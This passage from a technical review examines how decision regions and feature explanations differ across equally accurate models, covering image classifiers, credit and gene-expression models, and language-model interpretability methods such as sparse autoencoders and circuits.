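With an error of 4.7%, repeat runs of ResNet-18 can therefore disagree on at most 9.2% of ordinary images. In the supplement's figures, they disagree on about 4%. On the planes of blended images, they disagree on 16.3%, which is above the limit that would apply if the blends were ordinary images. This is the study's clearest evidence that networks trained for the same task can have different decision regions, because the architecture, training method and accuracy are all the same. It also shows that much of the difference lies away from the data.

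The comparison between architectures is weaker, although accuracy cannot explain all of the difference between them. The Mixer was more accurate than the transformer, but its decision regions were less consistent from run to run.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, largely removed the problem by comparing 69 image classifiers whose accuracies all lay between 79% and 83%. They used adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. If an alteration computed for one network also fools another, the two probably have boundaries in similar places near that image. Hwang and colleagues took images that both networks classified correctly, computed alterations for each network, and measured how often they fooled the other. They report the result on a logarithmic scale. Converted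 back to percentages, the averages are roughly as follows:

| What differs between the networks | Alterations that also fool the other network |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights only | 68% |
| Training recipe, same architecture (ResNet-50) | 26% |
| Training recipe, same architecture (vision transformer) | 31% |
| Architecture | 15% |

Broad architecture type, such as convolutional network or transformer, predicted similarity better than any of the other 12 design features studied. So architecture still matters when networks are about equally accurate. The last row somewhat overstates architecture's effect, because the 69 networks also differed in starting weights and partly in training recipe.

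An adversarial alteration resembles a counterfactual explanation, since both are small changes that move an input into another class. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how often a counterfactual for one network would work on another. The rates for counterfactuals may well be lower, because an attack usually pushes an image far past the boundary, while a counterfactual stops just beyond it.

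Hwang and colleagues also criticise the plane method. CIFAR-10 has only 120 combinations of three classes, so 500 planes can cover them all, but ImageNet, the dataset they used, has 1,000 classes and more than 160 million combinations. When they repeatedly compared two ImageNet networks using 100 planes each time, the score had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, about twice that of their own measure with a similar amount of computation. This is a reason for caution about plane scores on datasets with many classes, but it hardly affects the CIFAR-10 results.

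### Distance to the boundary and its curvature

By contrast, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that the training method affects the boundary much more than the architecture does. They compared four networks for CIFAR-10, training two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, both normally and with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data.

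For each of 100 test images, ten per class, they searched for the shortest change that would alter the network's answer, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. They also picked random directions between these and searched along each for the boundary. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

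| Length of change in the closest direction | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.3% |

The normally trained network's boundary was nearby in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, a change of 0.25 reduced accuracy to 10.5%. This is evidence against an older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on sharp spikes.

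The boundary between two classes consists of the points where their scores are equal. Its curvature at each point is how strongly it bends in each direction along its surface. Paiton and colleagues computed this from the first and second derivatives of the difference between the scores. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, most of all close to the images.

Switching architecture had a much smaller effect than adversarial training. The two normally trained networks had almost the same boundary distances. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had a boundary slightly further from the images. Curvature was also similar across architectures, although the check on the WideResNet used only ten images.

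However, Paiton and colleagues compared only two architectures, both convolutional networks with skip connections, and did not test a transformer. Somepalli and colleagues had found that networks of this kind have very similar decision regions. But the training contrast was extreme, because adversarial training is designed to push decision boundaries away from the data. The study shows that adversarial training has a larger effect than a change of architecture within one family. It does not show whether training matters more than architecture in general, and Hwang and colleagues, who compared whole families but left out adversarial training, found architecture more important.

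### Why overlap, distance and curvature can disagree

The two studies also measure different things. The reproducibility score measures overlap, which depends on where the boundaries lie, whereas distance depends only on how near a boundary comes to a particular input, in any direction. In the opening example, eye-screening programs A and B have the same boundary distance and curvature for a photograph with bleeding and deposit both at 0.9, because each boundary is a straight line 0.51 away. Yet the programs agree on only two-thirds of the square of possible inputs.

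Conversely, two classifiers can agree on almost all of the square while their boundaries differ in curvature or in distance from a given input. Suppose one has a straight vertical boundary through the middle of the square, and the other has a wavy boundary that swings 0.01 to either side of that line and repeats every 0.1. They agree on 99.4% of the square, but the wavy boundary bends as tightly as a circle of radius 0.025. Alternatively, a strip of the opposite class, 0.01 wide, could extend from the straight boundary towards an input 0.4 away and stop 0.05 short of it. This would reduce the input's distance to the boundary by seven-eighths but change the overlap by less than half a percentage point. A plane through three random photographs could easily miss such a strip.

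In real networks, adversarial training increases the distance from images to the decision boundary and reduces the boundary's curvature, but Lei and colleagues found that it also makes repeat runs disagree more. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks agree less on ordinary images as they become more robust. Different runs can all keep the boundary away from the training images and still put it in different places. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, which probably accounts for part of the extra disagreement.

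Networks with similar internal representations can still classify images differently. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that architecture family is the main predictor of how similar two networks' representations are, which is consistent with the results on decision regions. But *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that adversarial training leads even different architectures to ignore many of the same changes to an image. The 2025 study found a similar convergence in how adversarially trained networks form their representations, yet their agreement on ordinary images fell. It traces this mismatch to the final layers, which turn representations into classes.

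### Distance across training runs

Paiton and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network only once. To justify this, they trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from five random seeds (the numbers that fix all random choices in training). For a given image, the distance to the boundary varied less between seeds than between images for one seed.

Another MNIST result makes that check look less reassuring. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran a verification program on 100 test images per network. For each image, the program tried to prove that no change of up to a given size per pixel could alter the network's answer. At a size of 0.007, it succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard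 deviation between seeds of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

Much of this spread may come from counting how many images pass a fixed limit. The average success rate fell from 81.6% at a size of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, about 30 points per 0.001. If one seed's boundaries were all about 14% closer than another's, that alone could produce a gap of one standard deviation. Differences of this size are compatible with what Paiton and colleagues saw, since distances can vary far more between images. The program also had only five minutes per image, so it may have failed on some images because it ran out of time, not because a boundary was near.

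Choosing the seed with the best result does not reliably solve the problem. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the same seeds did well on both. The correlation between the halves was about 0.97 or higher for the digits, but as low as 0.31 for photographs of the surface of Mars, where the task was to detect frost.

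## How much feature explanations differ between equally accurate models

The decision regions of similar networks differ most on blended and altered images. Explanations can differ even for ordinary inputs that two models classify the same way. The causes include randomness in training, developers' choice of settings, and the model class, such as linear models or tree ensembles.

### Measuring agreement between explanations

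Two explanations can look alike on one of the measures of agreement researchers use and different on another. For example, if one model gives five features the attributions 10, 5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 10, 5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the explanations match on a measure that compares only the top two features but differ on one that compares the full ranking, because the last three features are in reverse order.

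| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* overlap | The share of the *k* highest-ranked features that both explanations include | 100% for *k* = 2 |
| Cosine similarity | The overall pattern of attributions, in which large ones dominate | 1.00 |
| Spearman rank correlation | The order of all features, each counting equally | 0.60 |

The two models differ only on features that hardly matter, and only the rank correlation reflects this difference. A low rank correlation can therefore exaggerate how much models differ, and a high cosine similarity can hide a difference.

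### Starting weights, data order and dropout

A neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through its training data in random order. Many developers also use dropout, which switches off random units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. To separate the effects of these three sources of randomness, Apicella and colleagues trained four pools of 100 networks. In each of the first three pools, they varied one source and kept the other two fixed. In the fourth, they varied all three. They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples a network processes before each update), for a total of 8,000 networks.

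The researchers used small fully connected networks for the three tabular datasets, which described spoken letters, handwritten digits and simulated waveforms. They used a ResNet for the two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

They kept the networks in each pool whose accuracy was within a set tolerance, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, of the best. They then took pairs of networks that put the same input in the same class and measured the top-*k* overlap of their attributions. They did this separately for gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, because different methods can also give different attributions for the same network.

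On the tabular data, attributions generally differed most between networks with different starting weights, and less between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. Agreement was also low when all three varied, which suggests that starting weights account for most of the disagreement. The pattern was similar for all four explanation methods.

On images, the three sources differed much less. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features whatever their starting weights. They also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 input contains about 307 values. But the number of values does not explain a higher average overlap, since two random rankings share 10% of their top 10% on average, however many features there are. The study changed the type of network along with the type of data,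 so its results cannot show why the sources differed less on images.

Another limitation is that the networks in the data-order and dropout pools all started from the same set of weights. This may be part of the reason their attributions are similar, and a different starting set might have produced more or less agreement.

Different starting weights also made the networks' accuracies vary more on tabular data, so fewer networks came close to the best one. These Rashomon sets were smaller but had higher ambiguity, defined here as the share of test inputs on which at least two networks in the set disagree. Adding networks to a set can never lower its ambiguity, so the sets' smaller size cannot explain the increase. The number of good models therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much they differ. On images, raising the tolerance admitted many more networks but hardly changed how similar their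 attributions were.

Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and usually stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. An input counts as ambiguous if even one of up to 100 networks disagrees, so two networks picked at random disagree much less often. At least one of the two must be wrong wherever they disagree, so if both are 86.7% accurate, which is typical of these CIFAR-10 pools, they can disagree on at most 27% of test images.

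An earlier study, *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022), found that starting weights and data order can change SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations considerably. Thackshanaramana notes in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) that the study did not control for whether the networks made the same predictions. Some of the differences in explanations may therefore have accompanied differences in predictions.

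### What an applicant for credit would be told

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured how often an applicant's explanation would change if a company replaced one good model with another. They used three datasets, one each for predicting missed credit card payments, serious delinquency on loans, and car insurance claims. For each task, they tried 408 combinations of model class and settings with three random seeds each, giving 1,224 models. The model classes were logistic regression (a linear model) and two kinds of neural network.

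They then compared models within two groups. The first had 100 models with the best combination of settings, differing only in their seeds. The second had the 36 best of the 1,224 models, which could also differ in settings, model class and training sample. They computed SHAP values for 1,000 people per dataset, using the same reference data and random draws for every model.

The table shows how often two models from the same group had different sets of top three features for the same person, and how often at least one top-three feature changed sign, meaning it raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

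| Task | Different top three, seed only | Different top three, 36 best | Change of sign, seed only | Change of sign, 36 best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Loan delinquency | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Insurance claims | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

Two models count as having a different top three if even one feature is replaced or changes sign. A change of sign is more serious, because an applicant's existing lines of credit might then count against them in one model and in their favour in another. Changing only the seed rarely caused such contradictions, but they were common among the 36 best models.

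Different decisions explain only part of the variation in explanations. In every experiment, two models disagreed on at most 12.7% of decisions when the threshold accepted half of all applicants. So even in the most consistent case, loan delinquency with only the seed varying, the two models must have made the same decision but had different top three features in at least 23% of comparisons.

A company cannot reliably find unstable explanations by checking where its models' predictions vary. The spread of the predictions for a person had almost no correlation with the agreement among the explanations on the credit card and insurance data, and a weak to moderate correlation on the loan data. A prediction depends on the value of the score at one point, while an explanation also depends on how the score changes around that point, so models with similar predictions can have different explanations.

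Brunet and colleagues also show why correlated features make contradictions more likely. In a linear model whose features average zero, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its value, so it changes sign when the weight does. They worked out how far a weight can move within the Rashomon set of a linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. Suppose two features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r*, and neither is correlated with any other feature. If the penalty is negligible, their analysis implies that either weight can be as far from its best value as

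$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-r^2}}$$

where ε is the tolerance in squared error. Compared with uncorrelated features, the range is 2.3 times as wide at a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 times as wide at 0.99. The wider the range, the more likely it is to include both positive and negative weights.

### Explanations of driving scenes

Random choices in training can also have large effects on tree ensembles. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's action, such as driving slowly or steering left, from descriptions of nearby objects' positions and movements. They trained 100 gradient-boosted tree models, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, using random subsets of the data and features for each model. All 100 performed within about 2% of one another. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which process all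 the objects in a scene together, and kept the 32 that scored within 5% of the best.

For each scene, the researchers used SHAP to rank more than 40 features of the object that human annotators had marked as relevant. They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and about 1/*m* on average when *m* models rank the features at random. The average was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks. A standard formula converts *W* to the average rank correlation between two models:

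$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

This gives about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks. Agreement was higher on which features ranked at the very top, so much of the disagreement was about the order of less important ones.

Among networks that identified the relevant object correctly, average *W* rose to 0.14, and in at least one scene *W* was 1. That 1 may not reflect perfect agreement between several networks, because *W* is automatically 1 if only one network gets a scene right. Having fewer correct networks to compare would also raise the average.

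The paper concludes that ambiguous explanations are inherent in the problem, but the large gap between the trees and the networks suggests that the choice of model also matters. The researchers could not tell whether the models relied on equally good reasons or some had learned spurious patterns. A car might reasonably stop for a pedestrian or for a ball rolling into the road, but their data had too little information to check such alternatives.

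### How one setting can choose a list of genes

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) isolates the effect of one, the strength of the penalty on large weights, in logistic regression models trained to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail tried 100 strengths on each of 100 splits of the data into training and test sets, for a total of 10,000 models. With this kind of penalty, each combination of split and strength has only one best model, so random seeds don't affect the result.

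Bensmail averaged each model's attributions over 200 test samples that were hard to classify. Models with strong and weak penalties gave the same prediction for 99% of cases and differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strong penalties and 87 for weak ones. The explanations changed gradually with the penalty and did not split into two separate groups.

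This matters for published findings because researchers often average attributions over several models and report the top genes as a biological result. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged attributions over 100 models (ten penalty strengths on each of ten data splits), once with mostly strong penalties and once with weak ones. Average accuracy differed by only 0.06 percentage points between the two sets of models. Each researcher set aside 25 genes that models across the full range of penalties had in common, then picked the top ten remaining genes from each set. On average, the two top tens shared only 2.4 genes.

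Averaging can also lead researchers to publish a list that does not explain any of the models whose accuracy they tested. With a conventional range of penalties, the closest single model had 41 of the 50 listed genes in its own top 50. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the list combined the genes typical of strong penalties with those typical of weak ones more fully than any model they had averaged.

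Correlated genes are a plausible cause, since a penalty on squared weights tends to spread weight across correlated features. In synthetic data, copying an informative feature was enough to produce multiple explanations. When Bensmail compressed the real genes into uncorrelated combinations, the differences disappeared. But the compression also discarded other information, so this does not prove that correlation was the cause.

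On the same data, changing only the seed had less effect on the explanations. For gradient-boosted trees with random subsampling, SHAP explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.984 across seeds. This may be much higher than the rank correlation in the driving study because cosine similarity gives little weight to minor features, and because Bensmail averaged the attributions over 200 samples before comparing them.

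Neural networks mostly agreed as well, but in 79 of the 100 splits, a few had SHAP attributions that pointed in the opposite direction. This group averaged about three of the 100 networks. It may have been an artefact of which score SHAP explained. The networks computed one score for each class, and only the difference between the two scores affected the predicted probability. Suppose one network gives "normal" a score of 0 and "tumour" a score of *s*, while another gives them −2*s* and −*s*. The difference is *s* in both cases, so the networks always predict the same probabilities, but their attributions for the "tumour" score are exact opposites. When Bensmail used LIME to explain the probability instead, the separate group disappeared.

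Changing the training sample had a much larger effect in another experiment. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting whether a tumour will resist radiation, using 915 tumours and 22,835 genes, and retrained the model on 20 different samples of the patients. The top-50 gene lists from any two models shared only about nine genes. When Bensmail explained two models on the same 40 patients, the lists still shared only about ten. When the model stayed the same and the patients changed, the lists shared about 47, so the disagreement came from the models rather than the patients used to explain them.

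These 20 models may not have been equally good, however. Their scores on a standard measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones ranged from 0.745 to 0.883. Each model was tested on a different set of only 183 patients, so chance probably accounts for some of this range.

### Trees and linear models

The largest comparison of model classes is by Thackshanaramana, who trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets. Thackshanaramana selected the test cases that all five models labeled the same, on average 68.3% of cases, and compared the SHAP values of every pair of models on each one. This gave 93,510 comparisons.

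The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the linear model. Overall, 35.4% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5. Six of the ten possible model pairs consisted of two tree models, so including more linear models would have changed this percentage.

Tree models can represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, but ordinary linear models cannot. For example, take two independent features between −1 and 1 that average zero, and compare these scores:

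$$\text{linear} = 2x_1 \qquad\qquad \text{interaction} = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$$

Both are positive exactly when *x*₁ is positive, so the two models always give the same label. A tree ensemble can approximate the second score by splitting on one feature and then on the other. The Shapley values are:

| Input | Linear model | Model with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |

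In the linear model, the attribution for *x*₁ depends only on *x*₁. In the other model, it also depends on *x*₂, because the Shapley formula splits the credit for the interaction equally between the two features. With more features, these differences can change how the features rank.

Linear models also can't represent curves. If both very low and very high blood pressure raise a patient's risk, a tree model can give a positive attribution at both ends of the scale. A linear model must give opposite signs at the two ends, or zero at both. So tree models and linear models can receive different explanations even when features do not interact.

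### Problems with the evidence on model class

Thackshanaramana considers a "same-split" control, which compared models trained on identical data, the study's central result. Pairs of XGBoost models (a popular kind of gradient-boosted tree) with different random seeds produced explanations with a rank correlation of exactly 1.000. Between XGBoost and logistic regression, the average correlation was only 0.369, and 61.9% of pairs fell below 0.5. Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap.

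This control probably compared each XGBoost model with an identical copy. The study used XGBoost's default settings, which, according to the documentation, train each tree on every row and column of the data. Without random sampling, changing the seed normally does not change the model. Bensmail makes the same point about boosted trees and turned on subsampling for this reason. In the driving study, boosted trees with subsampling had an average rank correlation of only about 0.31. The perfect correlation is therefore not evidence that explanations of tree models are stable.

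The main experiment is more informative than the control because it already compared models on the same test cases within each dataset and seed, and its tree models differed from one another. Its gap of 0.261 between the two average correlations is a fairer estimate than the control's 0.631, but other factors may have contributed to it.

The way the study computed SHAP values may explain part of the difference it found between tree and linear models. It used TreeSHAP for every tree model and KernelSHAP, which estimates the values from samples, for logistic regression, so only comparisons between a tree model and a linear one mixed the two estimators. Random estimation error seems to be a minor problem, since repeated KernelSHAP runs had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. But the estimators can treat absent features differently. Thackshanaramana describes TreeSHAP in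 terms of conditional averages, whereas KernelSHAP usually gives interventional values, which can differ from conditional ones even for the same model. The study could have avoided KernelSHAP by using the exact formula for linear models, which the paper includes.

A check on five of the datasets used one method, LIME, for all the models. The correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree and linear models, so the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which could make different model classes look more alike. The change of estimator could also explain it, and the results don't show which is responsible.

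The models also agreed only on labels, so one could give a case a 51% probability and another 99%, and both would count as making the same prediction. Logistic regression was less accurate, averaging 79.2% compared with 81.8–82.7% for the tree models. This difference exceeds Bensmail's one-point tolerance, so some of the gap in explanations may reflect how well the models had learned the task.

A separate experiment added neural networks:

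| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Neural networks agreed with one another only slightly better than with models of other classes. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this does not fully fit the idea that model class determines explanations, and suggests that random differences in training are responsible. That would be consistent with the effect of starting weights that Apicella and colleagues found. This finding also means that choosing a neural network does little to determine which explanation a user will get.

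### A theorem that does not hold as stated

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem to show that more data would not close the gap when the true relationship contains an interaction. As the data grow, tree models that give the same labels should converge to the same SHAP values, while the SHAP values of tree and linear models should stay a fixed distance apart.

The proof that explanations converge for tree models assumes only that the models give the same labels. If SHAP explains the labels, the same argument applies to a tree and a linear model that agree on labels, so their explanations should converge too, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. If SHAP explains the scores, agreement on labels does not guarantee that the explanations converge, even for two tree models, since *x*₁ + *x*₂ and its cube give the same labels but have different SHAP values.

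The theorem also states that the gap disappears if the true relationship has no interactions. This is wrong because tree and linear models can differ without any interaction, as in the blood pressure example. As evidence that interactions matter, the paper contrasts a text dataset, where 61.4% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, with a banknote dataset, where 12.3% did. But the text dataset has 856 features and the banknote dataset has four. With hundreds of features, many attributions are likely to be close to zero, where small differences can reorder them.

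These flaws do not invalidate the measured differences, and the worked example shows that interactions can cause such differences. But neither the theorem nor the control establishes that model class is the main cause.

### When such differences are harmless

Differences in explanations matter little if people use only the predictions. They can also be harmless if an explanation is meant to describe one particular model, since each model can have its own correct explanation. But an applicant may spend months acting on an explanation while the company replaces the model. Brunet and colleagues warn that explanations may be of little value without some assurance of how long the model will stay in use.

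Disagreement about the order of unimportant features is usually harmless, but explanations often also differ on the features that people notice. In Thackshanaramana's study, 76.8% of comparisons had at least one different feature in the top three. The paper proposes a reliability score that flags cases where several models' explanations disagree.

Replacing one feature in an explanation with a closely correlated one is harmless if both lead to the same action. If one credit model's explanation lists last month's late payment and another's lists one from the month before, the applicant may get the same advice from both. The replacement is no longer harmless if the features' values can diverge when the models are used, as *x*₁ and *x*₂ do at (2, −1).

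Correlated features may also have different meanings for the person reading the explanation. On a dataset for predicting income, the main features in the explanations were marital status, family relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. The relationship field includes the categories "husband" and "wife", so it conveys much of the same information as sex. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might still investigate the logistic regression model and pass the XGBoost model, even though both made the same predictions for the people compared.

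Differences between explanations are harder to dismiss in scientific research, where they can determine which genes a laboratory studies next. More training data may help. Poiret and colleagues (2023), cited by Apicella and colleagues, found that explanations became more consistent as the training set grew. But the explanations of Bensmail's penalised models differed even though the models were trained on the same patients and were about 98% accurate.

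Averaging several models' Shapley values is safe if the values all use the same scale and the same treatment of absent features, and if the team deploys a combined model that averages the models' scores. Shapley values are additive, so under these conditions their average is exactly the explanation of the combined model. Bensmail's simulated researchers did not meet these conditions, because they rescaled each explanation before averaging and did not build a combined model. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of spread with any averaged explanation, such as how often each feature appears among the most important ones, so that readers can see how much the models disagree.

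## Explanations of language models across models and training runs

A language model accepts text of almost any length on almost any subject, so its inputs have no fixed list of features. In a table of loan applicants, researchers can compare attributions for the third column across people and models because the column means the same thing for everyone, whereas the third words of two prompts have no such shared meaning. A language model still has decision regions, such as the set of all prompts to which it answers "yes", but nobody can draw them on a few axes. There is also no obvious way to blend three sentences into another, as Burgon and colleagues could with three X-rays.

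Researchers can explain a language model by computing attributions for the words in a single text, describing the model's internal parts, or reading the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

### Word attributions after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a language model that has already learned from general text, which means training it further on one task. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned the French model CamemBERT 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces. The runs used the same 8,000 articles and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layers, the order of the articles and the units that dropout switched off. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The researchers picked groups of models whose accuracies did not differ significantly and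 used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score each word.

The models classified two short news texts the same way, but the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.12–0.18 for one text and 0.34–0.47 for the other, depending on the group of models. For one article, the explanations for two seeds gave most weight to punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for a third favoured nouns such as "parties" and "government". An editor might conclude from the first two explanations that the model classifies by style, and from the third that it classifies by subject matter.

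LRP always returns the same scores for the same model and text, so the variation came from the trained models. But LRP scores can differ between networks that compute the same function, so the correlations don't prove that the models' outputs depended on different words. Deleting the highlighted words and comparing how each model's output changed would test this more directly.

In a follow-up, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) looked for conditions that make explanations more or less stable. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes that differed only in a first name, "John" or "James". The explanations from 100 fine-tuned models, all with perfect accuracy, were nearly identical, with almost all the relevance on the name. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second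 class. LRP cannot highlight a missing word, and agreement for that class fell to about 0.7.

This figure is the correlation between one model's explanation and the average of the other models' explanations, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures. With many models, it is roughly the square root of the average correlation between pairs, so a figure of 0.7 corresponds to an average pairwise correlation of about 0.5.

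The choice of task had the largest effect. Explanations were more stable when models sorted astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than when they sorted news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies. That fits the pattern in tabular data, where explanations vary most when several features could support the same prediction. But the abstracts also differed from the news and opinion texts in length and language, which may have contributed to the result.

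### Features from sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A single position in this list often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on these vectors to find units with clearer meanings:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

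Here *h* is the activation vector and *z* contains the strengths of thousands of features. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero, and training brings the reconstruction *ĥ* close to *h*. Each feature's direction is its column of *W*dec, and researchers name the feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest overall similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity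 of at least 0.7 in each case. Of the 32,768 features, 42% were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

One of the Pythia autoencoders had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. The language model was the same throughout, so all of this variation comes from the explanation method.

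Features that don't reappear across training runs may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features.

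The unstable features in different runs also covered similar regions of the activation space. Autoencoders may represent the same region with different axes, just as two people can describe the same spot on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in synthetic data, though they acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature. They compared only the decoder directions, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose used, which probably raised their match rates.

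An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without learning reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even at 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was close to the reference. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

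Plausible labels also don't guarantee that features are stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well.

### Whether a circuit is the only one

A circuit is a part of a network that can produce a particular behaviour on its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify a single circuit. They trained a tiny network to output "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three units each, it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had an average of 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates. In experiments with other seeds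 and sizes, no network had just one interpretation.

These explanations all describe one fixed network, so which one a researcher finds depends on the method. The test ran each circuit on its own, without checking that the full network relies on it, and a stricter test might rule out many of the 85. Networks that learned several tasks at once also had fewer valid explanations, which may reduce the problem in language models, but the number rose steeply with network size.

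Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers estimate how much each connection matters and keep the most important ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this procedure on 100 random resamples of the data for each of several tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.56.

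Changing the settings of the search could have a larger effect. In one task, the model had to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the same Llama model, and each circuit matched the model's output on about 80% of prompts. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. For another task, the circuits failed to match the model on at least about 70% of prompts, so their differences are weak evidence about how the model works.

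### Circuits in retrained models

To find out whether the models themselves differ, researchers have to apply the same test to each. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is "Anna". If the second sentence starts with "Anna" instead, the answer is "Ben".

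The researchers ran the model on both versions and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from one run into the other. (Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier tokens.) If the model's answer switched to the other name, those heads carried the answer. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that succeeded on more than 90% of 1,000 pairs of prompts:

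| Smallest set of heads | Training runs |
|---|---|
| One | 2 |
| Two | 4 |
| Three | 3 |
| More than two (smallest set found: five) | 1 |

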